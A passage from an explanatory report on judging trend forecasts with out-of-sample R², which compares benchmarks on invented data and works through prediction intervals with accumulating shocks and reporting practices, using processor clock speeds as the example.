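Out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared benchmark errors)

In their study, the forecast for each period comes from a regression that uses only earlier data. The benchmark is the average stock return up to that time. As before, a negative score means the benchmark was more accurate.

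One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, the ratio of consumption to wealth, was "strikingly successful" in the sample but performed poorly out of sample. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating its three components from a short record. Simple restrictions from economic theory helped more than a closer fit would have. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were cheap relative to earnings, which should predict high returns. But the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign, so the regression predicted that shares would do worse than safe assets. Setting such coefficients to zero never made the forecasts worse and usually improved them.

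The average past return is a demanding benchmark. Predicting it amounts to predicting that the price will grow from its latest value at its average rate. For a technology trend, the equivalent benchmark is the latest measurement plus average growth on the log axis, which is also Farmer and Lafond's forecast and is much harder to beat than a flat benchmark.

The six invented values from the start of the report (1, 8, 10, 100, 125 and 1,000) show how much the benchmark matters. The line fitted to them has an in-sample R² of 0.96 and predicts about 2,870, 10,400 and 37,800 for the next three years. In one hypothetical case, growth continues and the measurements are 4,000, 20,000 and 50,000. In another, growth slows sharply and they are 1,250, 1,600 and 2,000. The table gives the line's out-of-sample R² in each case, calculated on logarithms.

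| Benchmark | Growth continues | Growth slows sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six old values, in logs | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| No change from the latest value | 0.98 | −16 |
| Latest value plus average growth | −4.7 | 0.31 |

When growth continues, the line typically misses by a factor of 1.6, about the same as in the sample. It scores −4.7 against the last benchmark because that benchmark starts from the latest value and typically misses by a factor of only 1.2. When growth slows, the line typically misses by a factor of eight but still scores positively against two of the three benchmarks. The last benchmark does even worse because it starts from a higher value and grows faster.

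The sign of an out-of-sample R² shows only whether the model's forecasts were closer to the actual values than the benchmark's, not whether they were good. An analyst who uses this measure should always name the benchmark.

### A range that allows for accumulating shocks

The same six values also show how much a prediction interval depends on whether shocks persist. If each deviation from the line is temporary and independent, the standard regression formula gives a 95% range for three years ahead that runs from one-fourteenth of the forecast to 14 times the forecast.

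If shocks accumulate, the analyst works from the yearly changes in the logarithm instead. These are 0.90, 0.10, 1.00, 0.10 and 0.90, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.46. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, with five changes and a lead time of three years, the standard error of the forecast is:

0.46 × √(3 + 3²/5) = 1.01 decades

With only five changes, the estimate of the standard deviation is very uncertain, so the 95% range is 2.78 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. That comes to 2.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than 600. If the analyst already knew the size of the shocks, perhaps from similar technologies, the range would shrink to a factor of about 95.

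A factor of 600 is probably too wide for this series. Small and large changes alternate, which suggests that part of each deviation is temporary. But five changes are too few to establish that, and Farmer and Lafond found most of their own series much too short for the standard test of whether shocks are permanent. They also cite several studies in which intervals based on in-sample residuals were too narrow. With a record this short, it makes sense to report both ranges, because the choice between them matters more than R².

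### What a trend claim should report

An R² is harmless if it is reported with the figures a forecaster needs. The examples below show what an analyst could have reported about processor clock speeds in 2004, when the twelve-point fit had an R² of 0.97.

- The residual factor gives the typical miss as a multiple, and a wider range of data doesn't automatically improve it. For clock speeds, it was 1.6.
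- The number of decades spanned shows how much of a high R² could come from range alone. The processors spanned 3.7 decades, so even a residual factor of two would have given an R² of about 0.93.
- The number of independent points matters because related products repeat much of the same information. Three of the twelve processors (the Pentium Pro, II and III) shared a basic design, and two more were versions of the Pentium 4. Measuring more often doesn't solve this problem. If shocks accumulate, the average growth rate depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them, so monthly data give twelve times as many points as yearly data but no more certainty about that rate.
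- A plot of the residuals against time can reveal a bend that R² hides. It is better used to question the fitted form than to choose its replacement, because the clock-speed residuals suggested accelerating growth just before growth nearly stopped.
- Forecasts under rival forms show how much depends on the choice of curve. For 2024, the forecasts would have ranged from 3.8 gigahertz if growth stopped at once to about 6,000 if it continued at the rate since 1993.
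- Hindcast errors need to be listed by lead time, because an average over all lead times can hide large errors far ahead. A line fitted up to 1993 was too low by a factor of 2.2 after two years, 2.5 after six and 7.4 after eleven. The analyst should use every feasible cut-off date, or choose the dates before seeing the results, and add hindcasts of similar technologies if the series is short.
- A prediction interval should allow for accumulating shocks and for error in the growth rate, since both matter more at longer lead times. For clock speeds in 2024, that meant a factor of about 80 either way. The analyst should also say that this range assumes the trend itself won't change.
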